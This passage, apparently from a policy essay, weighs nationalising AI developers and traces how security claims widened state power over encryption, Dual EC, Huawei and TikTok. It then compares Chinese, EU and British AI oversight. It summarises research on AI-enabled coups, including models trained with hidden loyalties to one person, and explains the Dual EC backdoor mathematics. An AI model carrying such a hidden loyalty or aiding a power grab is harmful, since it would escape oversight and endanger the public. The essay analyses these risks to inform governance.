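He then argues that private laboratories cannot protect such models from Chinese intelligence, and that one theft of the weights could erase the American lead. The danger is serious, but state ownership is not the only remedy, since defence contractors guard secrets under government rules without belonging to the government. Governments are not reliably better at keeping secrets either. Klaus Fuchs passed designs to Moscow from inside the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and in 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen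 from the NSA. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), thought it unclear whether a single project would be more secure, since it would get more protection but also attract more spies.

Outside defence circles, the most appealing argument for state control of AI developers is accountability. Aschenbrenner would rather trust a public chain of command, backed by courts and a legislature, than a chief executive. But state control often means control by the president. Congress has not written the rules for military AI, as Rozenshtein complains, and secrecy would prevent courts and voters from scrutinising much of a national project. The White House has still not published its framework for reviewing models, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which suggests the public would learn little about a state-owned project.

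The last premise is the race with China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this reasoning is self-defeating. If such AI would give one country decisive military power, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a similar objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Supporters can answer that China may go ahead whatever Washington does. That is a fair reply to proposals that the US stop alone, but it doesn't explain why a state project would provoke fewer attacks than private companies do.

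### The case against it

The strongest objection concerns what a government could do with the finished system. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar point out that seizing power has always needed many people. Soldiers and officials must carry out orders, and they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

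The three authors describe several ways this could happen. A leader could deploy systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into models that others then rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to unmatched abilities in hacking, weapons development or strategy. The danger of exclusive access grows if one project holds all the best models, as it would under a state monopoly.

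The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace soldiers and officials, which has not happened. It also applies to companies, since a chief executive could install a hidden loyalty in AI systems just as a president could. Defenders of state control can fairly say that elections, courts and inspectors restrain a president more than shareholders restrain a founder who holds a majority of the votes. Opponents can reply that private laboratories at least restrain each other. Anthropic's refusal in February mattered little to the military because OpenAI and Google could supply it instead, and the Pentagon's pressure mattered less to Anthropic because it had other customers. A single state project would remove both alternatives.

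It would also remove more ordinary outside checks. A government office now tests models that others built, and customers, security researchers and foreign testers can contradict its findings. A government that built the models would be testing its own work, and classification rules could keep poor results secret. An independent inspector could help, but CAISI's experience suggests that officials can easily silence one inside the executive.

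The effect of a single project on the speed of AI progress is harder to judge. Combining every laboratory's chips and researchers could speed up progress, while ending competition and requiring security clearances could slow it down. Hadshar and Davidson did not think it obvious which effect would be larger, and they tentatively concluded that a single project would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. People who think AI is already moving too fast might welcome a slowdown, so it is an objection only for those who want to win the race.

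When a government nationalises a company, it must normally pass a law, pay the owners and answer for what happens next. When officials influence a company through a licence, a shareholding or a phone call to directors, the company remains legally responsible for decisions that may not have been its own. These gradual steps have the advantage of being easier to reverse than nationalisation, but they are also easier to take without a debate.

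Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that could work under either form of ownership. Developers should train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and no single group should have exclusive access to the strongest abilities. Following the first recommendation would create a legal risk for an American developer, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, training restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it whatever the motive. The Pentagon could therefore use a model's refusal to help with a coup in its case for excluding the company.

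## How security arguments have enlarged the state's role in technology firms

Governments used security arguments to gain influence over technology companies long before the disputes of 2026. Four well-documented cases concern encryption, random numbers, mobile networks and TikTok. None of them followed the full sequence that critics often describe, in which officials declare something a threat, set ordinary procedure aside and keep their evidence secret, judges defer to them, and the new power remains after the threat has passed. Each of these steps has nevertheless happened.

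### Why a security claim adds to official power

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation, a theory of how an issue becomes a security matter. They studied what happens when somebody calls something a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that, in their account, security concerns survival in any of five areas: military, political, economic, environmental or societal. An official announces that something valued, such as the banking system, may not survive unless the government acts at once. The announcement is a speech act, meaning that it performs an action, as a promise does, rather than only describing the world. If the audience accepts the claim, officials can take steps that the rules would normally forbid. Léonard and Kaunert stress that acceptance is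 essential and that, until it is given, the claim is only an attempt at securitisation.

Stritzel (2007) thought scholars had only begun to develop this idea into a full theory. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, Floyd objects more specifically that the theory counts a security claim as successful only if it leads to extraordinary measures. A takeover review breaks no rules, yet it can change a company's plans. The theory also cannot distinguish officials who are right about a danger from those who are wrong, because its founders deliberately left that question out.

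In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government expands during a war or depression and afterwards gives up only part of what it gained, so each crisis works like a ratchet. He thought the new powers last because new agencies and the firms that profit from them lobby for their survival, courts have already approved the powers, and the public has grown used to them. The Defense Production Act fits his argument well, since the parts that Congress kept have lasted more than 70 years beyond the Korean War. The main objection is that crises explain too little, since Congress created Medicare in 1965 without a crisis of that kind, and wartime petrol rationing ended within days of Japan's surrender.

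State power can also grow without any emergency. Eichensehr and Hwang's *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023) describes how governments have merged economic security with national security and now review more business deals, some of which the parties then renegotiate or abandon. Their *National Security Creep in Cross-Border Investments* (2022) noted that CFIUS, the interagency committee that examines foreign investments in the United States, had just reviewed a record number of deals, and that Britain had blocked its first under a new law. The definition of security has widened too. A 2022 order told CFIUS to weigh supply chains, technological leadership and personal data, according to Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control*. The golden share in US Steel came out of a CFIUS review.

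The main defence of the state's larger role is that the dangers have multiplied, as Irregular Warfare Initiative's *CFIUS* argues. For example, a foreign owner can learn a lot about soldiers from an app that records where they jog. The number of reviews is also a poor measure of interference, because most deals go ahead. Presidents formally blocked only eight deals between 1990 and the end of 2024, though that figure leaves out those that companies changed or dropped under pressure.

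Secrecy and judicial deference reinforce each other. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), three widows sued over a military plane crash, and the air force refused to hand over its accident report. Without reading the report, the Supreme Court accepted that it might contain secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. But deference has limits. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a navy site, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it.

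### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, as New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* recounts. Officials argued that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption to hide from wiretaps and spies. Their reasoning was sound, but they kept much of their evidence secret, so the public could not judge how often encryption was used this way.

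In April 1993 the Clinton White House proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had developed for telephones, according to InsideSources. The chip encrypted calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and would combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that critics asked why criminals would buy a phone the government had said it could tap, and why anyone should trust a cipher the NSA had designed in secret.

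The White House let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they found no significant weakness. Public analysis after its release in 1998 broadly supported them. But the cryptographers had reviewed only the cipher, so their approval gave no assurance about the rest of the system. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that let officials find the key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to test whether data is valid. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could feed the chip random blocks until one passed. This took about 65,536 attempts, the number of possible 16-bit values, or roughly 42 minutes on the prototype he tested. The user then had strong encryption that the government could not read.

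The government also used export licences. From the start of 1997, a company could export products with 56-bit keys if it promised to develop, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. The licences covered sales abroad, but they gave the government leverage over products that Americans would also use. The limits on key length also kept American products weak enough for criminals to break. A 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than the 40-bit keys that companies could already export freely, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found one in under three days.

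Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the export controls in court. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) notes that exporters could almost never get a judge to review a licensing decision without claiming a constitutional violation. Bernstein claimed that the government was making him ask permission to speak. A trial judge agreed in August 1997 but suspended her order during the appeal, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. On 6 May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

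On 30 September, an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of the appeals court's judges could rehear the case. The government had announced two weeks earlier that it would loosen the controls, and it issued new rules in January 2000. The larger group never ruled on the case.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that government-held keys were defeated decisively by industry's warning that they would hold back American technology companies abroad. Such warnings were plausibly decisive for the export rules too, since no final judgment had forced the government to change them, though fear of losing in court probably helped. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) gives a full history of these disputes.

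### Dual EC and trust in NIST

Encryption depends on random numbers because a key that an attacker can predict protects nothing. In 2006 NIST, now CAISI's parent agency, published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One of these, Dual EC, came from the NSA.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result is extremely hard. The generator holds a secret number s. It calculates sQ and releases most of one coordinate as its random output, then calculates sP and uses one of its coordinates as the next secret number.

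Whoever chose the points could have chosen them so that P = dQ, for a number d that nobody else knew. That person could take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and recover sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated this in August 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew d, and NIST left the method in the standard with the NSA's points.

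In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describing a programme to influence commercial encryption standards. The New York Times reported that NSA memos pointed to Dual EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it dropped the generator in 2014. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual EC its default under a $10 million NSA contract. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed product. Nobody has published d, the secret number needed to use the suspected back door, so the public evidence for it is strong but circumstantial.

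The episode also showed that others can exploit one agency's back door. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that intruders had replaced the Q point in Juniper's version of Dual EC with their own.

The NSA had influence over NIST because the law required NIST to consult it and because the NSA knew more about cryptography than NIST did. Officials had not declared an emergency or gone to court. Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire enough cryptographers to assess the NSA's advice and reject it where necessary. NIST has since held an open competition to choose encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and anyone could try to break the candidates.

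Secret influence can also make honest work look suspicious. For years, outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the central tables of the 1977 Data Encryption Standard. Around 1990, researchers found that those tables resisted an attack that only a small circle had known about. The same problem could affect AI testing, where security officials join CAISI's evaluations and the NSA sets a classified threshold, because outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell good advice from interference.

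### Huawei's testing centre and the British ban

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened a testing centre in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided what it tested. The testing centre's staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters did not interfere. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, published an annual report.

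According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. The software for one 4G mast contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common security component. A later version of the software had only six copies, but it still seemed vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The testers could not be sure that the code they had read matched the code running in British networks.

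The board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, but the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. This made the report more credible, because an accusation of sabotage would have been politically useful in 2019. The Huawei executive on the board agreed to the text, and the board saw no need for a confidential annex. In 2019 the centre also found a flaw "of national significance" that Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. But the centre tested only Huawei's products, so the reports could not show how competitors' products would have scored.

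These findings did not lead directly to the ban. In January 2020, when the 2019 report was already public, ministers excluded "high risk" suppliers from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limited them to 35 per cent of the equipment that connects phones to masts. On 15 May the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to build chips that Huawei had designed.

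The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to either redesign its products around other companies' processors or recreate the chip industry's tools without American technology, which would normally take decades. Either way, Britain would be buying equipment that its testers did not understand. The sanctions also stopped Huawei from sending some products to its own testing centre. On 14 July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020). The oversight board stated in its *Annual Report 2020* that it had no input into the decision.

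Political pressure mattered too. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the ban as giving in to Washington and to many Conservative members of parliament. Segal (2020) also cited the pandemic and China's crackdown on Hong Kong. The technical explanation is still credible, because the sanctions changed what Britain would be buying. But the United States had opposed the January decision, and its export controls then made that decision much harder to sustain, so its leverage over Huawei also gave it leverage over the British government.

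In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that the sanctions did not cover. That solved the access problem but not the problem of the redesigned products, so ministers could reasonably keep the ban. The board's *Annual Report 2021* said Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, but found no overall improvement in the company's engineering.

The ban rested on guidance until October 2022, when the government sent legal directions to 35 network operators under a 2021 Act. This procedure was better than the one in 2020. Ministers first consulted Huawei and the operators, extended two deadlines that might have caused outages, and set out all their reasons in a notice to Huawei, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

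Public scrutiny has since declined, and the public could learn more about the risks of Huawei equipment in 2019, when ministers allowed it, than during its removal. The government has closed the oversight board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, whether the four largest phone companies had met the deadlines. Ofcom replied in April that the ministry would hold that information, and warned that a national security exception might apply to future requests (*Freedom of Information request* (2026)).

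### The forced sale of TikTok's US business

TikTok, a video app with more than 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump called it a threat and moved to ban dealings with it under emergency economic powers. Two courts blocked the ban because it went beyond those powers. The Biden administration negotiated safeguards with ByteDance in 2021 and 2022 but found the company's proposal insufficient. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold its US business.

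The U.S. government argued that China could obtain Americans' personal data through TikTok and secretly change what they saw on it. The public evidence for the data claim was substantial, since the app could collect users' contacts, locations and private messages, and Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data. But the government did not publicly show that China had obtained Americans' data this way.

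The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law without dissent on 17 January. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a fairly lenient test, because concern about data is unrelated to what users say. They deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use its control of ByteDance, and declined to rely on the claim about manipulation. TikTok objected that other apps collect as much data. The justices answered that a government may address a problem in parts, and that a foreign adversary's control set TikTok apart.

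In its TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court did not use the classified evidence that the government had submitted and TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". Free Press' *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns* criticised the justices for not deciding whether the First Amendment applied. The justices had about a week after oral argument to decide the case, and they stressed that a law aimed at any other company would need separate analysis.

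The government then did not enforce the law. Biden left enforcement to his successor, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Law* (2025). TikTok went offline and returned almost at once, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly. The sale closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the new company, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, took 15 per cent each. ByteDance also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which was to retrain it on American data.

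Some members of Congress feared an urgent danger, but the separation came a year late and was only partial. The postponements kept the app available during the negotiations, which many users wanted. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so nobody else could easily challenge the postponements. A president therefore had wide discretion over whether a company survived, and could use it to influence who bought the business.

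### Where the sequence fails to fit

| | Encryption | Dual EC | Huawei | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials publicly declared a threat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| They set ordinary procedure aside | Partly, by treating software as a munition | Yes, covertly | Partly, since the ban had no legal force until 2022 | Partly, since Congress named one company |
| Evidence was secret | Partly | Yes | Not the test findings | Some, but the justices did not use it |
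| Courts deferred | No | No case | No major case | To Congress, but not to the president in 2020 |
| The power outlasted the threat | Mostly not | No, NIST withdrew the method | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Encryption is the clearest exception to the ratchet. The government gave up most of its control even though strong encryption still hampers investigators. It kept some reporting and classification rules, as Higgs would expect, but companies now sell strong encryption worldwide. Industry, civil liberties groups and many cryptographers joined in opposing the controls. Huawei and TikTok had far fewer defenders in Western legislatures, which may explain more of the difference in treatment than the strength of the evidence does.

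Some of the threats were real, which a theory that treats every security claim as a bid for power would miss. Huawei's engineering was poor. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained the data of American journalists while looking for the source of leaks. The employees were not Chinese intelligence officers, but the incident showed that people at ByteDance could access the data.

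The Banbury centre is the best evidence that security testing need not expand into control of a company. In eleven years its testers did not try to decide Huawei's prices, customers or management. Ministers took the larger decisions separately and answered to parliament for them. Because the centre was independent of politics, it also could not protect Huawei from a political decision.

### Signs that a security reason is sound

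Officials with a good case can usually show their evidence to somebody neutral, even if they cannot publish it. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed encryption policy in this way. Thirteen of its 16 members obtained clearances and heard the classified arguments. They concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secrets, and recommended looser export controls. Such a review works only if the reviewers can disagree in public and see the whole system, and the Clipper reviewers saw only the cipher.

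Equal treatment of similar firms is another good sign that a restriction is meant for security. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had left other violent media alone. The justices distinguished that case in the TikTok ruling because foreign control was relevant to the danger. The useful test is therefore whether the feature that sets a company apart is relevant to the hazard. One AI model may be alone above a danger threshold for months, and restricting only that model would then be fair, provided that officials also restrict the next one to cross the threshold.

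A government's own conduct is often the most revealing evidence of whether its security argument is a pretext. In December 2018, after Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States, Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if it helped secure a trade deal. The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025, while the law that classed the app as a threat was in force and before any sale. Judge Lin relied on a similar inconsistency when she compared the Pentagon's friendly emails to Anthropic with its claim that the company was a danger. But inconsistency can have innocent causes, since departments disagree and new officials reverse old policies. It is stronger evidence of pretext when the same officials contradict themselves within days.

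Courts can also reject an official's stated reason when the record shows that it was found after the decision. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the commerce secretary said he planned to add a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had then looked for a department to request it, and the Supreme Court held that his stated reason was contrived. The Court ruled under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not allow the same challenge to an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received.

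## Where China, the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line

American courts can reject a government's contrived reason only where the law lets them examine the record. Other governments have set different rules on who may examine an AI model, under what law and with what right of appeal. China requires companies to assess a chatbot for political opinions as well as technical faults before they offer it to the public. The European Union has written into law powers much like those US officials improvised in June 2026. Britain tests models only with the developer's consent, but it can give technology companies secret orders and has reportedly done so to Apple.

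### China's assessment and filing

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023. If a service offered to the public in mainland China can shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its safety and file the results with the regulator. Almost any general chatbot fits that description. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. A company that uses a model only internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to file.

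In China, an AI company tests its own model or pays an outside firm to do so, and officials then check the results. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also putting questions to the models directly, often about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months.

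The official test is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it is partly meant to support filing, so companies have little reason to test in any other way. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped draft it. Chinese developers can read the pass marks in advance, unlike American developers, who cannot see the NSA's classified threshold.

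The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
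| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical harm, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial advice | 40 |

A company needs at least 2,000 questions and can choose the subjects of 870 of them. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

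A single pass mark for all 31 risks can hide a serious weakness. If a company writes only the minimum 50 questions on terrorism, a test that draws 1,000 of its 2,000 questions will include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 dangerously would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. American and British testers report hacking scores separately, so they would notice a comparable weakness more easily.

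The standard also requires ordinary security work. Companies must check models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that somebody has planted), watch for malicious prompts and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve customers. But its list of 31 risks does not include hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons, the main subjects of American and British tests. The closest risks on the list are terrorism and endangering national security.

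An invented question shows how one test can serve both safety and censorship: "How can fifty strangers meet at a railway station without the police finding out beforehand?" Refusing to answer would protect the public if the person asking were planning an attack, but would help the police prevent a protest if they were planning a peaceful vigil. A company could file the question under terrorism or under "undermining national unity and social stability". Both categories are in the first group, and a refusal earns the same mark under either, so nobody can tell from the score which purpose the test served.

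The political purpose is clearer in the questions a model must answer. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image and history, so a company cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics. If a user asks how China chooses its leaders, the model is marked down for refusing to answer or for giving an answer that testers think harms the national image. Testers anywhere can agree on whether a hacking program works, but judgments about harm to the national image depend on who is making them.

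A company that skips the filing process risks losing its service. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI rules in 2025, describes a national campaign that first targeted unfiled models. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. The review also describes official emergency guidance that treats serious violations of socialist core values as comparable in severity to large data leaks.

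General administrative law lets a Chinese company ask a higher authority to reconsider a decision, or sue. Neither route gives much protection in practice, because the company will need the same regulator's approval for its next service. No developer is publicly known to have won such a case.

### State shares in Chinese internet companies

The Chinese state can also influence some companies as a shareholder. A state investor typically buys about 1 per cent of an important subsidiary and receives a seat on its board. In 2020 an investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration paid about 10.7 million yuan for such a stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network. Weibo told its American shareholders that the investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions on content and future fundraising. State investors took a similar stake in ByteDance's main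 Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and the Financial Times reported one in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

ByteDance and Alibaba are also leading AI developers. No public evidence shows that a state director has decided what an AI model may answer, and officials hardly need a director for that because they can already reject the service at filing. A director can, however, learn of a company's plans much earlier and object before it acts. The American golden share in US Steel also comes with a board seat, but its known vetoes cover plants and investment, not what people may read.

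### China's planned AI law and export controls

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation on AI. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese news report, safety standards would cover models from development to use, and developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and room to experiment under supervision. In May, China's Justice Ministry had promised comprehensive legislation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). A duty to disclose incidents would improve safety. It is too early to tell whether the law will separate technical tests from political ones.

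In October China's government proposed export controls that also mix safety with other aims. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain size or performance thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited "safety and controllability" and the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. Yet the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The exemption makes more sense if officials also want to protect China's commercial position. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export list as a catalogue of technologies that give China leverage abroad.

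The Chinese procedure was nevertheless more open than the American procedure in June. Beijing published the draft thresholds and gave the public a month to comment, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect at once and set no threshold. But Chinese exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, before anyone had commented.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and more on those whose models could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This list is broader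 than the hazards American and British testers concentrate on, but it does not include a model criticising a government.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July and postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*), but it did not change the date for general-purpose models.

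The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

The Commission can then request corrective measures, which under the European Commission's *Article 93* include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that deliberately or negligently ignores such a request.

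The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This keeps test questions secret, so the developer cannot train its next model to pass them. But companies use the same logs to detect theft, and without them a developer could hardly prove that an official had misused its model.

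In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the company has breached the Act. This is the closest European equivalent to Lutnick's order, but Lutnick did not have to accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. Requiring evidence of a breach gives companies more protection but makes the European power less effective against danger, because a developer can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model.

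Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can read most of the Commission's file. Corrective measures follow EU product law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond but in urgent cases allows it to be heard after the measure is taken.

The EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*) and can cancel, reduce or increase fines. Judicial review can overturn a decision but takes years. In 2024 EU judges annulled a €1.49 billion competition fine that the Commission had imposed on Google in 2019. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company whose model was banned would also have to ask for a quick temporary order suspending the ban.

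### How Brussels has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered their compliance with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

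The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and would use its formal powers when talks are not enough. By early December it had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or the withdrawal of a model under these powers.

The Commission's experience before August shows that having a law does not guarantee access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while AISI had already tested the model. The Commission can now compel access, but it may not have enough staff to use that power well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cited a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

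### Are the EU's powers leverage over foreign companies?

Critics in Washington see European digital rules as a way to take money from American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

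A more careful version of the objection applies whatever the Commission's motives. Most companies with frontier models are American or Chinese, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on foreign companies. The Commission chooses whom to investigate first, and it also promotes European technology and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. It has told developers that it will place more trust in those who sign its voluntary code of practice, and that the others can expect more requests for information. A company that already obeys the law may therefore sign to avoid scrutiny.

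Defenders reply that the Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The French developer Mistral is subject to the same rules and signed the code. The Commission can fine a company only for a breach listed in the Act, and foreign companies can challenge a fine in court on the same terms as European ones.

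The reply largely answers the charge of discrimination, but the Commission still has discretion over timing and targets. It has leverage because companies want access to the European market. Using that leverage to make a developer fix a dangerous model is ordinary regulation. Opening or dropping an investigation to obtain a trade concession would be an abuse. There is no public evidence that the Commission has done either under the AI Act. Trump's threat also shows that a foreign government can use trade pressure to weaken European safety enforcement.

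It is a smaller problem that the Commission enforces both safety and copyright duties. A developer worried about one investigation might be more accommodating in the other. But both duties are in the Act, so the company can see which one the Commission is enforcing.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British system grew out of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed there to "deepen access" to their models, and the government had no plans for specific legislation. AISI still tests models under voluntary agreements and lets developers decide what to do about the results.

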